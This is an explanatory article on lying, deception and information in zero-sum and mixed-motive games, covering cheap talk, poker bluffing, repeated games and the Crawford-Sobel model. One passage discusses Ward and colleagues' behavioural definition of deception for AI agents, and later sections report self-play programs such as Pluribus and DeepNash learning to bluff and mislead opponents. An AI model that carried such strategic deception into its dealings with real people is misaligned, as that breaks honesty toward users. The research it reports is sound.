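# When Lying Pays: Communication in Zero-Sum and Mixed-Motive Games

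## Games, messages and what counts as a lie

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. A game consists of players, the moves open to them, what each player knows when moving, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. One branch is about communication, where a player who knows something sends a message to a player who has to act. Two questions in this branch are when the listener can learn anything from the message and when the speaker does better by sending a false one.

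The economist Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that messages with no direct effect on payoffs work differently between players with common interests than between players with opposed ones, according to *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024). In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel built the standard model of cases where the players' interests partly align.

### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

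The simplest communication game needs two players and a coin. The coin lies under a cup, and heads and tails are equally likely. One player, the sender, looks at it and says "heads" or "tails". The other, the receiver, has not looked and has to guess. The fact that the sender knows and the receiver does not is called the state. In this guessing game the receiver earns 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The sender's payoff depends on whose side she is on. An aligned sender earns 1 when the guess is right (each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's):

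| Aligned sender | Guess heads | Guess tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Coin shows tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a common-interest game, since both players rank the outcomes alike. An opposed sender earns 1 when the guess is wrong:

| Opposed sender | Guess heads | Guess tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Coin shows tails | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Here the payoffs in every cell add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Subtracting a half from every payoff makes them add up to zero, which is why such games are usually called zero-sum. The subtraction doesn't change either player's preferences, so constant-sum and zero-sum games are strategically equivalent.

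Most dealings between people are mixed-motive games, in which interests coincide in part and conflict in part. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer that has to choose a job for her:

| Sally and her employer | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

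If Sally's ability is high, both she and the employer want her in the demanding job. If it is low, she still wants that job, but the employer would much rather give her the other one. Words alone cannot help the employer here, even though their interests align when her ability is high, because Sally wants the employer to think she is able whether or not it is true. If a low-ability Sally instead got a payoff of 0 from a demanding job she could not cope with, the problem would disappear, because she would want the employer to think she is able only if she is. Honest talk depends on whether what the sender wants the receiver to believe changes with the true state.

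Interests can overlap in many other ways. The players may agree only on the best action, or only in some states. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) reduce this variety to one number. They count the pairs of actions that sender and receiver rank in opposite order in each state, average the counts across states, and rescale the result so that 1 means identical rankings and 0 means reversed rankings in every state. The measure is crude because it ignores how strongly each player prefers one action to another.

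### Cheap talk and costly signals

The sender's words in the guessing game are cheap talk: messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin think that calling such messages worthless is a verbal confusion, because people respond to them and those responses affect payoffs. An aligned sender who misinforms the receiver, for example, loses 1 because the receiver then guesses wrong.

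A costly signal is an action that conveys information and also affects the sender's own payoff. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) describes the two founding cases. In Michael Spence's model of the labour market, able workers buy education to distinguish themselves from less able ones. In Amotz Zahavi's account of animal signals, a strong deer grows extra-large antlers to show that it can survive the handicap. Both cases depend on a difference in costs. If education were equally easy for less able workers, they would buy it too, and employers could infer nothing from a degree. Dean's Columbia lecture *Cheap Talk* (2017) explains that costly signals stay honest because their costs differ between senders, whereas cheap talk is free for every sender. Any honesty in cheap talk must therefore have another source, normally some overlap of interests.

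With hard evidence, the messages available to the sender depend on the state, whereas with cheap talk every message is available in every state. A sender who can lift the cup may choose to keep it down, but she cannot show heads when the coin shows tails.

### Equilibrium and babbling

To predict what players will say and believe, game theorists look for an equilibrium. In a communication game, this consists of a rule for the sender (which message to send in each state), a rule for the receiver (which action to take after each message) and the receiver's beliefs after each message. In equilibrium, the sender cannot gain by changing her rule alone, the receiver's actions are the best available given his beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the sender's rule by Bayes' rule after every message she actually sends.

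In the guessing game with an aligned sender, both players earn 1 every time if the sender reports the coin honestly and the listener believes her. Neither can do better, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium if she says "heads" for tails and "tails" for heads, and he guesses the opposite of what he hears. Farrell and Rabin point out that "swordfish" and "sauerkraut" would work as well, provided that the listener understands the code.

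There is also an equilibrium in which the messages convey no information. If the sender picks her words without regard to the coin, the receiver has no reason to listen, and if he doesn't listen, she has no reason to choose her words differently. His guess is then correct half the time. Economists call this babbling, and it is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game, even when the players' interests align. When their interests are opposed, the babbling payoffs are the only equilibrium payoffs, for reasons given in the proof for zero-sum games.

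Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd when the players' interests agree and they share a language. People start from the usual meaning of familiar words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, rather than treating the words as noise. That seems right for people, but it is much less obvious for players who have no shared language to start from. Such players may not reach an informative equilibrium even when one provably exists.

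### How much a message tells

A message is informative if it changes what a rational receiver believes about the state. Mutual information measures the size of this change in bits, averaged over all states and messages. For states s and messages m, it is the sum of P(s, m) · log₂[P(s | m) / P(s)], where P(s | m) is the probability of the state once the message is known. In the guessing game, the receiver starts one bit short of knowing the coin. Mutual information is 1 bit if the sender's word always matches the coin, about 0.19 bits if it matches three times in four, and zero if it matches half the time. Because mutual information measures how strongly messages depend on the state, not whether they are true, it is also 1 bit if the word never matches. A receiver who knows that the sender is always wrong can work out the coin from the false word.

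A receiver may ignore an informative message, so Godfrey-Smith and Martínez compute the mutual information between states and the receiver's actions, which can never exceed the information in the messages. They built a game with three equally likely states in which sender and receiver rank the actions in reverse order in every state, and found an equilibrium that transmits 0.67 of a possible 1.58 bits. In one state, each player's second-best outcome is nearly as good as the best, which gives them some common ground that the rankings don't show. Such games were rare in their random samples, and this equilibrium is fragile. They make no such claim for constant-sum games. The term "opposed interests" therefore needs care, because reversed rankings leave a little room for informative talk and strictly opposed payoffs are a more demanding condition.

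### Informative, false, deceptive

False, uninformative and deceptive messages are different things, though people often treat them as the same. The reversed code in the guessing game shows the difference. Every statement the sender makes under that code is false, but the receiver decodes every one correctly and nobody is worse off. If an opposed sender replaces her without the receiver's knowledge and the coin shows heads, the new sender can mislead him into guessing tails by truthfully saying "heads".

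Letters of recommendation work a little like this. If every referee exaggerates and every reader allows for it, "outstanding" deceives nobody, and an accurate "good" may get a good candidate rejected. An exaggerated claim that everyone discounts is called puffery, while misleading people with true statements is called paltering.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* as Sobel 2020) analyses these cases formally. Sobel starts from messages with accepted meanings, each of which corresponds to a set of states. A message is a lie if the state that the sender knows to hold is outside that set, true if it is inside, and the whole truth if it is the only state in the set. Motive and audience play no part, so irony counts as lying. Many philosophers would also require an intention to deceive, but Sobel cites an experiment by Linda Coleman and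 Paul Kay that favours his definition. They gave people eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three factors affected whether people judged the statement a lie, and the speaker's belief mattered most.

Deception, on his account, concerns what the receiver comes to believe. Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m. The message is deceptive in state θ if the sender had another message n, one that would have left θ some probability, such that

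μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1 and ρ(θ) = 0.

The beliefs after m are then a mixture of the beliefs after n and beliefs that give the truth no chance. With only two states, a message is deceptive if another message would have left the receiver more confident of the truth. Suppose the coin shows tails, and the receiver would be 80% sure of tails after hearing "tails" but only 20% sure after hearing "heads". Saying "heads" is then deceptive, with p = 1/4. It follows that a sender always has some message that does not deceive, and that she cannot deceive a receiver who ignores her. Babbling is therefore never deceptive, even when the sender lies often.

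Sobel adds two terms for consequences, damage and bluffing. A message does damage if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. A bluff is a deceptive move that the sender would not have made if the receiver had known the state. Cheap talk at equilibrium contains no bluffs in this sense, because messages make no difference to a receiver who already knows the state. A large bet on a poor poker hand is a bluff but not a lie, because a bet has no literal content.

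Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors proposed a definition of deception for AI agents, based on intention, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As restated in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), the definition holds that agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. Both belief and intention are defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false. It intends an outcome if it would be content to follow some other policy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

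The example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees the choice and decides whether to attack, which he wants to do only against a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits her type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). At equilibrium she always defends, and the target attacks only if she retreats. A weak signaller therefore earns 2 by defending, but would earn only 1 by retreating honestly. Her choice to defend meets all the conditions. The target acts as though she were strong, which is false and which she does not believe. She defends to prevent the attack, since she would retreat if he were never going to attack.

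Defending conveys no information in this game because both types do it. The target's belief stays at 90%, and mutual information is zero. The weak signaller still deceives the target, including by Sobel's test, because a retreat would have moved the target's belief towards the truth. The definitions give different results in other cases. Suppose a message leaves the receiver 60% sure of the truth when another would have left him 90% sure. The message is deceptive by Sobel's test, but he guesses right either way, so on the behavioural reading he has no false belief. Or suppose a trusted sender with no stake in the matter names a side of the coin at random. If she is wrong, her message is deceptive by Sobel's test but not by Ward's, because she did not intend to deceive.

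Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, propose a third test, which counts a message as deceptive if its content is false and it benefits the sender and harms the receiver. On their view, a sender who sends the same message in two states, so that the receiver settles for an action that does fairly well in both, is withholding information rather than deceiving. For studying what a game rewards, the most useful definition of deception includes motive, so that to deceive is to cause a false belief in another agent in order to gain by it. A sender can profit from deception in this sense whether or not she lies, and she can also lie without deceiving.

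### Right on average, wrong in the case at hand

A rational receiver knows how often senders lie and allows for it. Suppose a sender says "heads" whenever a fair coin lands heads, and also half the time when it lands tails. The receiver hears "heads" in three rounds out of four and gives heads a probability of two thirds, which is how often the message is true. In the remaining quarter he hears "tails" and is certain the coin landed tails. His average probability for heads is one half, the same as before he heard any message. Whatever rule the sender follows, the average equals the receiver's initial probability, as long as he applies Bayes' rule to the sender's rule.

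Sobel argues that false beliefs and deception can occur in equilibrium, though some economists infer that they cannot, and this game supports him. The receiver has the right rates but still guesses wrong in one round out of four. He knows this will happen and accepts it because ignoring the sender would make him wrong in two rounds out of four.

So a lie can succeed against a rational listener. Whether the liar gains by it is a harder question, as a mating game that Shea and colleagues analyse illustrates. A male gets 2 from mating and 1 if he is refused. A female gets 2 from a high-quality mate, 0 from a low-quality one and 1 from refusing. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. At one equilibrium, all high-quality males and a third of low-quality males display, and females accept half of those who do. A low-quality male who fakes and succeeds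 nets 1.5, against 1 for not displaying. But faking is common enough at this equilibrium that, counting the failures, it also averages 1.

In that game, the difference in costs makes the display worth heeding. Cheap talk is costless for every sender, so it has no such difference. In the guessing game, an aligned sender has no reason to lie, and a receiver gains nothing by listening to a sender he knows is opposed. A costless lie can benefit the sender at equilibrium only if something keeps the receiver listening even though some senders deceive him. One possible reason is that he cannot tell whether a sender is aligned or opposed.

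## Pure conflict: why words are ignored and bluffs are not

In the guessing game, an opposed sender wins when the receiver guesses wrong. If he understands her position, no mixture of truth and lies earns her more than silence would, even if she tells the truth often to keep him listening and lies when it matters.

### Why talk changes nothing

Suppose the receiver gets u(a, s) from action a in state s and the sender gets −u(a, s), so their payoffs add up to zero. Let V be the highest payoff the receiver can expect if he hears nothing. This is the maximum over actions a of the sum of P(s) · u(a, s) over all states s, where P(s) is the initial probability of s. Consider any equilibrium of this game.

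1. The receiver gets at least V. He can ignore every message and take his best uninformed action, which earns V on average whatever the sender says. If his equilibrium rule earned less than that, he would gain by switching.
2. The sender gets at least −V. She can babble, for example by saying the same word in every state. The receiver's action then has no connection with the state, however he interprets her, so he can expect V at most. If her equilibrium rule earned less than −V, she would gain by switching.
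3. The two payoffs add up to zero. Since he gets at least V and she gets at least −V, he gets exactly V and she gets exactly −V.

In the guessing game the payoffs add up to 1 and V is 1/2, so each player wins half the time when both play optimally. If the sender tells the truth three times in four to win the receiver's trust, he follows her advice and wins three rounds in four. If she lies three times in four, he does the opposite of what she says and wins just as often. She can win half the time only if what she says is unrelated to the coin.

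Only the third step needs the conflict of interest. When the sender and receiver have aligned interests, each can still guarantee a payoff of one half, the receiver by ignoring the sender's messages and the sender by babbling. But the total of their payoffs isn't fixed, so both can earn 1.

People often loosely say that messages in zero-sum games carry no information. Wolitzky says this in his opening slides, but later gives the exact result that all equilibria are payoff-equivalent to babbling. The difference matters when the receiver starts with a strong opinion. Suppose the coin is loaded and lands heads 80% of the time. The opposed sender says "tails" whenever it lands tails, and also half the time when it lands heads. After "heads" the receiver is certain of heads. After "tails" his probability for heads falls to two thirds. Her messages carry about 0.17 bits of information, but he guesses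 heads either way and wins 80% of the time, just as he would without her. Since both words lead to the same guess, she has no reason to change her rule, so this is an equilibrium.

The same holds in every zero-sum equilibrium. After each message, the receiver's best action is at least as good as the one he would have taken without a message. If it were strictly better after any message the sender actually uses, his average payoff would rise above V, which the proof rules out. So he may learn something, but never anything he needs to act on. With a fair coin he learns nothing, because any message that moved him off 50% would give him a better guess.

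In the loaded-coin game, a sender who says "tails" when the coin shows heads is lying and, by Sobel's test, deceiving, but she does no harm and gains nothing.

### Announced moves

A player can also talk about what she is going to do. In matching pennies, two players each hide a coin under a hand, heads or tails up. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the faces agree and loses 1 if they differ. Without any talk, either player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, and neither can guarantee more.

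Suppose the mismatcher announces "I will play heads" before they choose. If the matcher believed her, he would play heads, and she would want to play tails. If he expected that trick, he would play tails, and she would want to keep her word. As before, each player can secure 0 by randomising, regardless of the announcement. Since the payoffs add up to zero, each gets exactly 0 in every equilibrium.

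This also determines how she must play after speaking. Suppose that after saying "heads" she played heads 60% of the time. The matcher would answer with heads and win 0.2 a round on average. At equilibrium he cannot exploit her play after any announcement, so she plays heads exactly half the time whatever she has said, and he cannot predict her move from her words. If the rules forced her to keep her word, she would lose every round, so a player who can make herself believed is at a disadvantage in this game.

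The argument also applies beyond matching pennies. By the minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v, such that one player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least v and the other can hold that payoff to at most v. If the players can talk beforehand, in both directions and over any number of rounds, each can still choose words at random, ignore the other's, and play the strategy that guaranteed v in the silent game. The value of the game with talk is therefore also v. This holds even when one or both players have private information.

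### A bet is different

Poker is a zero-sum game, yet players mislead each other all the time through their bets. A very small version of the game is enough to show how.

The pot holds 1 chip. The bettor looks at her hand, which is a sure winner or a sure loser with equal chance. The caller knows the odds but not the hand. She can check, in which case they compare hands and the better one takes the pot, or she can bet 1 more chip. If she bets, he can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1 chip himself, and then they compare hands. Each cell gives the bettor's payoff, then the caller's:

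| Bettor's hand | She checks | She bets, he folds | She bets, he calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Loser | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 2 |

She should always bet a winner, since betting never earns less than checking and earns more if he calls. If she never bluffs with a loser, he learns to fold whenever she bets, and her winners earn only the pot. Noam Brown, one of the two researchers behind the poker program Pluribus, explained in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that you need to bluff because an opponent who knows you bet only good hands will fold. But if she bluffs with every loser, he learns to call every time.

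She does best at the bluffing rate that leaves him indifferent between calling and folding. Let q be the share of her bets that are bluffs. If he calls, he wins 2 against a bluff and loses 1 against a winner, so calling earns him 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average. Folding earns him 0, so he is indifferent when q = 1/3. Since she bets all her winners, and winners and losers are equally common, she reaches this rate by betting half of her losers.

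He must also call at a rate that makes her indifferent between bluffing and checking with a losing hand, or she would change how often she bluffs. Let c be the probability that he calls. When she bluffs, she wins 1 if he folds and loses 1 if he calls, so her expected payoff is (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c. Checking a losing hand earns her 0. The two payoffs are equal when c = 1/2, so he calls half the time.

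These are equilibrium strategies, and they are worth 0.75 to the bettor and 0.25 to the caller. If nobody could bet, each would get 0.5. The bettor's gain depends on the bluffing rate when the caller knows that rate and replies as well as he can:

| Share of losers she bets | His best reply to a bet | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fold | 0.50 |
| A quarter | Fold | 0.625 |
| Half | Either | 0.75 |
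| Three quarters | Call | 0.625 |
| All | Call | 0.50 |

At equilibrium, a single bluff earns an average of 0, the same as checking, because she wins a chip when he folds and loses one when he calls, and each happens half the time. A policy of bluffing is still profitable because it raises what she earns on her winning hands. Since she sometimes bluffs, he has to call half of her bets, and her winning hands earn an average of 1.5 chips instead of 1.

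Larger bets allow more bluffing. With a pot of 1 and a bet of B, the same two conditions give a bluffing rate of B/(1 + B) on losing hands and a calling rate of 1/(1 + B). If she bets twice the pot, she bluffs with two out of three losing hands, he calls one time in three, and her average rises to about 0.83. A bigger bet is always better for her in this game because she knows whether she will win. A real player seldom knows that, and can lose a large bet to a stronger hand.

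The caller responds to a bet but would ignore a remark, because a bet has different consequences for a winning hand and a losing one. Before she acts, he gives her a 50% chance of holding a winner. After a bet he puts it at two thirds, and after a check at zero. Suppose she says "I have a winner" before deciding whether to bet. The remark doesn't change her payoff with either hand, so she would make it just as readily with a loser. By the general argument, the value of the game stays at 0.75 with or without the remark. But if she bets and he calls, she wins 1 more chip with a winner and loses 1 more with a loser. This difference stops her from betting every loser, so a bet remains some evidence of a good hand.

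The proof that worked for words also fails for bets at its first step, which relies on the listener losing nothing by ignoring the speaker. To ignore bets, the caller would have to fold to all of them or call all of them. If he always folds, she bets every hand and takes the whole pot. If he always calls, she bets only her winning hands, which earn her 2 chips half the time, an average of 1 chip again. Either way he averages nothing, instead of the 0.25 chips he can secure by calling half the time.

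### When knowledge is best left unused

A player who knows something can give it away by acting on it. This hardly matters in a game played once, but in a repeated game the opponent can study earlier moves. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the theory in the 1960s, and Renault sets out their standard examples in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. He illustrates the problem with a conflict in which one side can understand the other's internal communications. That side gains by acting on what it overhears, but each time it does, the enemy has more reason to suspect a leak.

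In the best-known example, a fair draw selects game A or game B, and only one player learns which. The two then play that game repeatedly. In each round the informed player picks Top or Bottom while her opponent picks Left or Right, and he pays her the amount in the table. Both see the moves, but he does not see the payoffs.

| Her payoff | A, Left | A, Right | B, Left | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
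| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If they played only one round, she should play Top in game A and Bottom in game B. He would have to guess the column, so her expected payoff would be 1/2. But if they play again, he can tell from her first move which game they are in. From the second round on, he plays Right in A or Left in B, and she gets nothing.

She can instead forget what she knows and toss a coin between Top and Bottom in every round. Whichever column he picks gives her a payoff in only one of the two games, and only against one of her rows, so she expects 1/4 per round. Using the information at once secures a total of 1/2, so ignoring it puts her ahead from the third round on. In the long run, no strategy can guarantee her more than 1/4 per round.

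To see why no compromise does better, let p be the probability he assigns to game A. If she plays without regard to the true game, choosing Top with probability 1 − p, she earns u(p) = p(1 − p) against either column, the most she can secure without revealing anything. This payoff peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2 and falls to zero as he approaches certainty. If she lets her moves depend a little on the true game, p will sometimes rise and sometimes fall, but its average must stay at 1/2, as it does for any receiver who applies Bayes' rule. If p moves to 1/4 or 3/4 with equal chance, her payoff drops from 4/16 to 3/16 per round.

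She is not deceiving him here, since he gives each game a probability of a half from beginning to end and is right to do so. She is withholding information. In other games she does better by giving some of it away. Renault's third example has three columns:

| Her payoff | A, Left | A, Middle | A, Right | B, Left | B, Middle | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
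| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If he knows the game, he plays Middle in A or Left in B and loses nothing. If she reveals nothing, he can play Right and lose nothing on average. Her best plan is to reveal part of what she knows. In game A she chooses Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in game B she reverses these probabilities. She then repeats the chosen row for ever. Seeing Top repeated leaves him 75% sure that the game is A, and with that belief he loses at least 1 per round on average whichever column he plays. A quarter of the time, he sees the row that suggests the wrong game. She could also announce the row at the start. This would be informative, but he would learn as much from watching her first move, and the value of the game would still be 1.

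Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all such cases. The long-run value of the game is the height, at the initial probability, of the lowest curve that lies on or above u(p) and never bends upwards (mathematicians call this curve the concavification of u). If u itself never bends upwards, as with p(1 − p), the informed player should reveal nothing. If u dips between two higher points, she should reveal just enough to move her opponent's belief to one of those points. In Renault's simplest example, u is −p(1 − p), which dips all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, so she can use everything she knows from the first round.

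She can reach that height because, by choosing how her first move depends on the state, she can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the initial probability. She cannot exceed it because the opponent's beliefs cannot keep changing forever. Starting from even odds, Renault's bound implies that his probability changes by at most 5 percentage points per round on average over 100 rounds, and by at most half a point over 10,000. Eventually he learns almost nothing new from her moves, and from then on she earns about as much as she would by ignoring her information.

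The theorem concerns players who care about their long-run average payoff. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended part of it to other payoffs that depend on long-run play. The most the maximising player can guarantee is still the concavification, but in one of their examples the opponent cannot hold him to that amount, so the game has no value.

### What self-play produced in poker

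In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The programmer supplies the rules and a reward for winning. If bluffing is part of playing well in a zero-sum game with hidden cards or pieces, it should appear in these programs even if nobody programs it in.

Libratus, which Brown built with Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at poker in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes an interview in which Brown recalls that the program often made overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Human players sized their bets in relation to the pot, and the overbets put them in very difficult positions because they could not tell whether the program was bluffing. Large bets have a similar effect in the small game above, where a bet of twice the pot supports more bluffs than a bet equal to the pot. The players could communicate only through the size and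 timing of their bets.

Two years later, Brown and Sandholm showed in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus was stronger than top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus bluffed with weak hands even though, according to Facebook AI, it learned by self-play "with no examples or guidance on strategy".

Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, counted bluffs in a simplified form of poker with one private card each and one public card. They trained two algorithms against each other for 100,000 games. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) tracks how much better each alternative move would have done, which is called its regret, and shifts towards moves with high regret. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the payoff of each move from experience and uses no game theory. The researchers then logged another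 100,000 games. They counted a raise as an attempted bluff if the player had no pair and a card below a ten, and as a successful one if the opponent folded at once.

Both algorithms bluffed. CFR bluffed more often, but about the same share of each algorithm's bluffs succeeded. A second, stricter count, which compared each raising hand with the hands that usually made the same raise, found fewer bluffs but the same pattern. The researchers conclude that bluffing comes from the game, not the algorithm. Theory supports that conclusion well, but the experiment alone supports it only modestly. Win rates were still changing at the end of training, and the researchers say that play had not reached equilibrium. Counting weak-hand raises also counts mistakes as bluffs. Since a bluff succeeds when the opponent folds, similar success rates reflect how often each program folded more than how well it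 bluffed.

More recent programs use simpler methods. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for two-player no-limit hold'em that does not search ahead during play. The paper reports that over a million hands against Slumbot, an established poker program, the agent gained an average of 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand. The paper describes this result as not a decisive win.

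Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained an agent called Solly to play a reduced form of Liar's Poker. Players hold hidden digits and take turns making ever higher claims about how often some digit occurs across all hands, until someone challenges the last one. Solly reached an elite human level, winning over half its hands. The claims can be true or false, so a false one is closer to a lie than a poker bet is. But a player who is challenged on a false claim loses the hand, so the claims are not cheap talk.

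### Stratego, and how programs learn to be unpredictable

Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Each side secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board. The opponent sees where the pieces are but not what they are, and players reveal two pieces only when one attacks the other. The higher number usually wins, but there are a few exceptions. For example, the Spy beats the 10 if it attacks first. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag.

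*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, which learned entirely by self-play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website. In one of them, it chased an 8 with a Scout, which is only a 2, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent steered the 8 towards his Spy, attacked the supposed 10 with the Spy, and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its 10 so that the opponent took it for a weaker piece, attacked it with an 8, and lost the 8.

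DeepNash also passed up captures to keep its pieces secret. In one position it could have taken a 6 with its 9 but gave that move no weight. The researchers think this was probably because the capture would have exposed the 9. In another position it had lost a 7 and an 8 but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, because it knew most of the opponent's strong pieces while its own remained hidden. Aumann and Maschler's informed player faces the same choice between using an advantage now and keeping it for later. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "bluffing" and "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way. Their examples are selected games, so they show that such moves occurred but not how often.

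DeepNash was weaker against people than its Gravon ranking suggested. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and that the remaining players did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Its losses included games against most of the top-ranked players it met.

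Those doubts do not apply to their own program, Ataraxos. In July 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew it would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. The training cost less than $8,000, against an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. Players who watched Ataraxos found its pieces harder to read than a human player's. It used some familiar bluffs sparingly and used others that people consider far too risky. It surrounded its Flag with Bombs about two thirds of the time, so an opponent could not rely on finding it there. These are observers' impressions of style, not counts of bluffs, but they fit the theory, which predicts that opponents can exploit a player who always protects the Flag in the same way, just as they can exploit one who never bluffs.

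Nobody wrote a bluffing rule into DeepNash or Ataraxos, but their designers took steps to make self-play settle on a stable strategy, which simple self-play often fails to do. In matching pennies, if one program plays heads too often, its opponent learns to exploit this. The first program then shifts to tails, the opponent follows, and the two can cycle without ever learning to randomise. Perolat and colleagues dealt with this by penalising departures from a reference strategy. Once learning settles under that penalty, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference. In simple zero-sum games, repeating this procedure provably leads to equilibrium.

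Sokota and colleagues used a related method. They pushed the program towards random play, strongly at first and then gradually less, and made smaller updates to it as it improved. When they relaxed the push too quickly, the program gained strength at first but then became predictable, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit. So the programs learned to bluff without being told to, but through methods that people had designed to find or preserve unpredictable play.

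Training only on wins and losses has also worked in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players fight over a map and each sees only part of it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report that their agent came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

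### What the result depends on

The proof about words needs exactly two players. With three, the payoffs can add up to zero while two players gain together at the expense of the third. If the guessing game gives the sender and receiver 1 each for a right guess and takes 2 from a bystander, the total is always zero, yet the sender benefits from being truthful. Contests between hidden teams are zero-sum in this weaker sense, and talk can matter a great deal in them. The two-player theorem also does not cover six-player poker, so Pluribus's success there is an empirical finding.

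The players' payoffs must also be strictly opposed, not just their rankings of the actions, and both players must know it. If the receiver thinks the sender might share his interests, he could miss good advice by ignoring her.

An equilibrium assumes that both players are rational and understand each other's strategies. But people sometimes believe an opponent, and a receiver in the guessing game who trusts the opposed sender can lose every round instead of half of them. Learning programs that have not yet reached equilibrium can also reveal information that they would later withhold. The receiver can still guarantee himself half the rounds by ignoring the sender, however well or badly she plays.

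## Partly shared interests: why advice becomes vague

A receiver loses nothing by ignoring an opponent, but most advice comes from people who want roughly what he wants. A head of department who knows how much money a project needs may want the finance director to grant slightly more. She doesn't want far too much, so he can learn something from her request, but he would be unwise to take it at face value. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when the receiver knows about the sender's bias, she can tell him roughly where the state lies, and her description gets less precise as the bias grows.

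### The model

The guessing game has two states and two guesses. Here the state θ can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the receiver's action a is a number too. The sender sees θ and sends any message she likes, at no cost. The payoffs are

receiver: −(a − θ)²

sender: −(a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants his action to match the state, and the sender wants the action to exceed the state by b. This gap, called the bias, is the same in every state, and both players know it. Both want a higher action when the state is higher.

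Because losses are squared, an action that is 0.2 off produces four times the loss of one that is 0.1 off. The receiver therefore does best by choosing the average of the states he still considers possible. If he has heard nothing useful, he chooses 0.5 and his expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

### Why full honesty collapses

Suppose b is 0.1 and the sender always reports the state exactly. A receiver who trusts her reports sets his action equal to her number. When the state is 0.4, she would like him to choose 0.5, and she can get that by saying 0.5. So she adds 0.1 to her reports. Once he realises this, he subtracts 0.1, and she then does better by adding 0.2. Each time he corrects for her exaggeration, she exaggerates more, so they never reach a point where both are content.

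Using a different code doesn't help, because under any code that let the receiver work out the state exactly, the sender in state 0.4 could send the message for state 0.5. So no equilibrium is fully informative, however small the bias.

Gaps between the possible states can keep a biased sender honest. Wolitzky gives an example with four states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, the sender in state 0 gains by claiming 1/4, since an action of 1/4 is 1/16 from the one she wants, while an action of 0 is 3/16 away. If her bias were below 1/8, she would be honest, because even the smallest available lie would lead to an action further from the one she wants than the truth would. When the states form a continuous range, she can always exaggerate by the right amount.

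### How the intervals arise

Rough reports can survive even though exact ones fail. At equilibrium, each message leads the receiver to take a particular action, though several messages may lead to the same one. The sender chooses a message that leads to the available action closest to θ + b. This target rises with θ, so as θ increases she switches only from lower actions to higher ones. The states that lead to any given action therefore form an unbroken interval, and the receiver learns only which interval the state is in.

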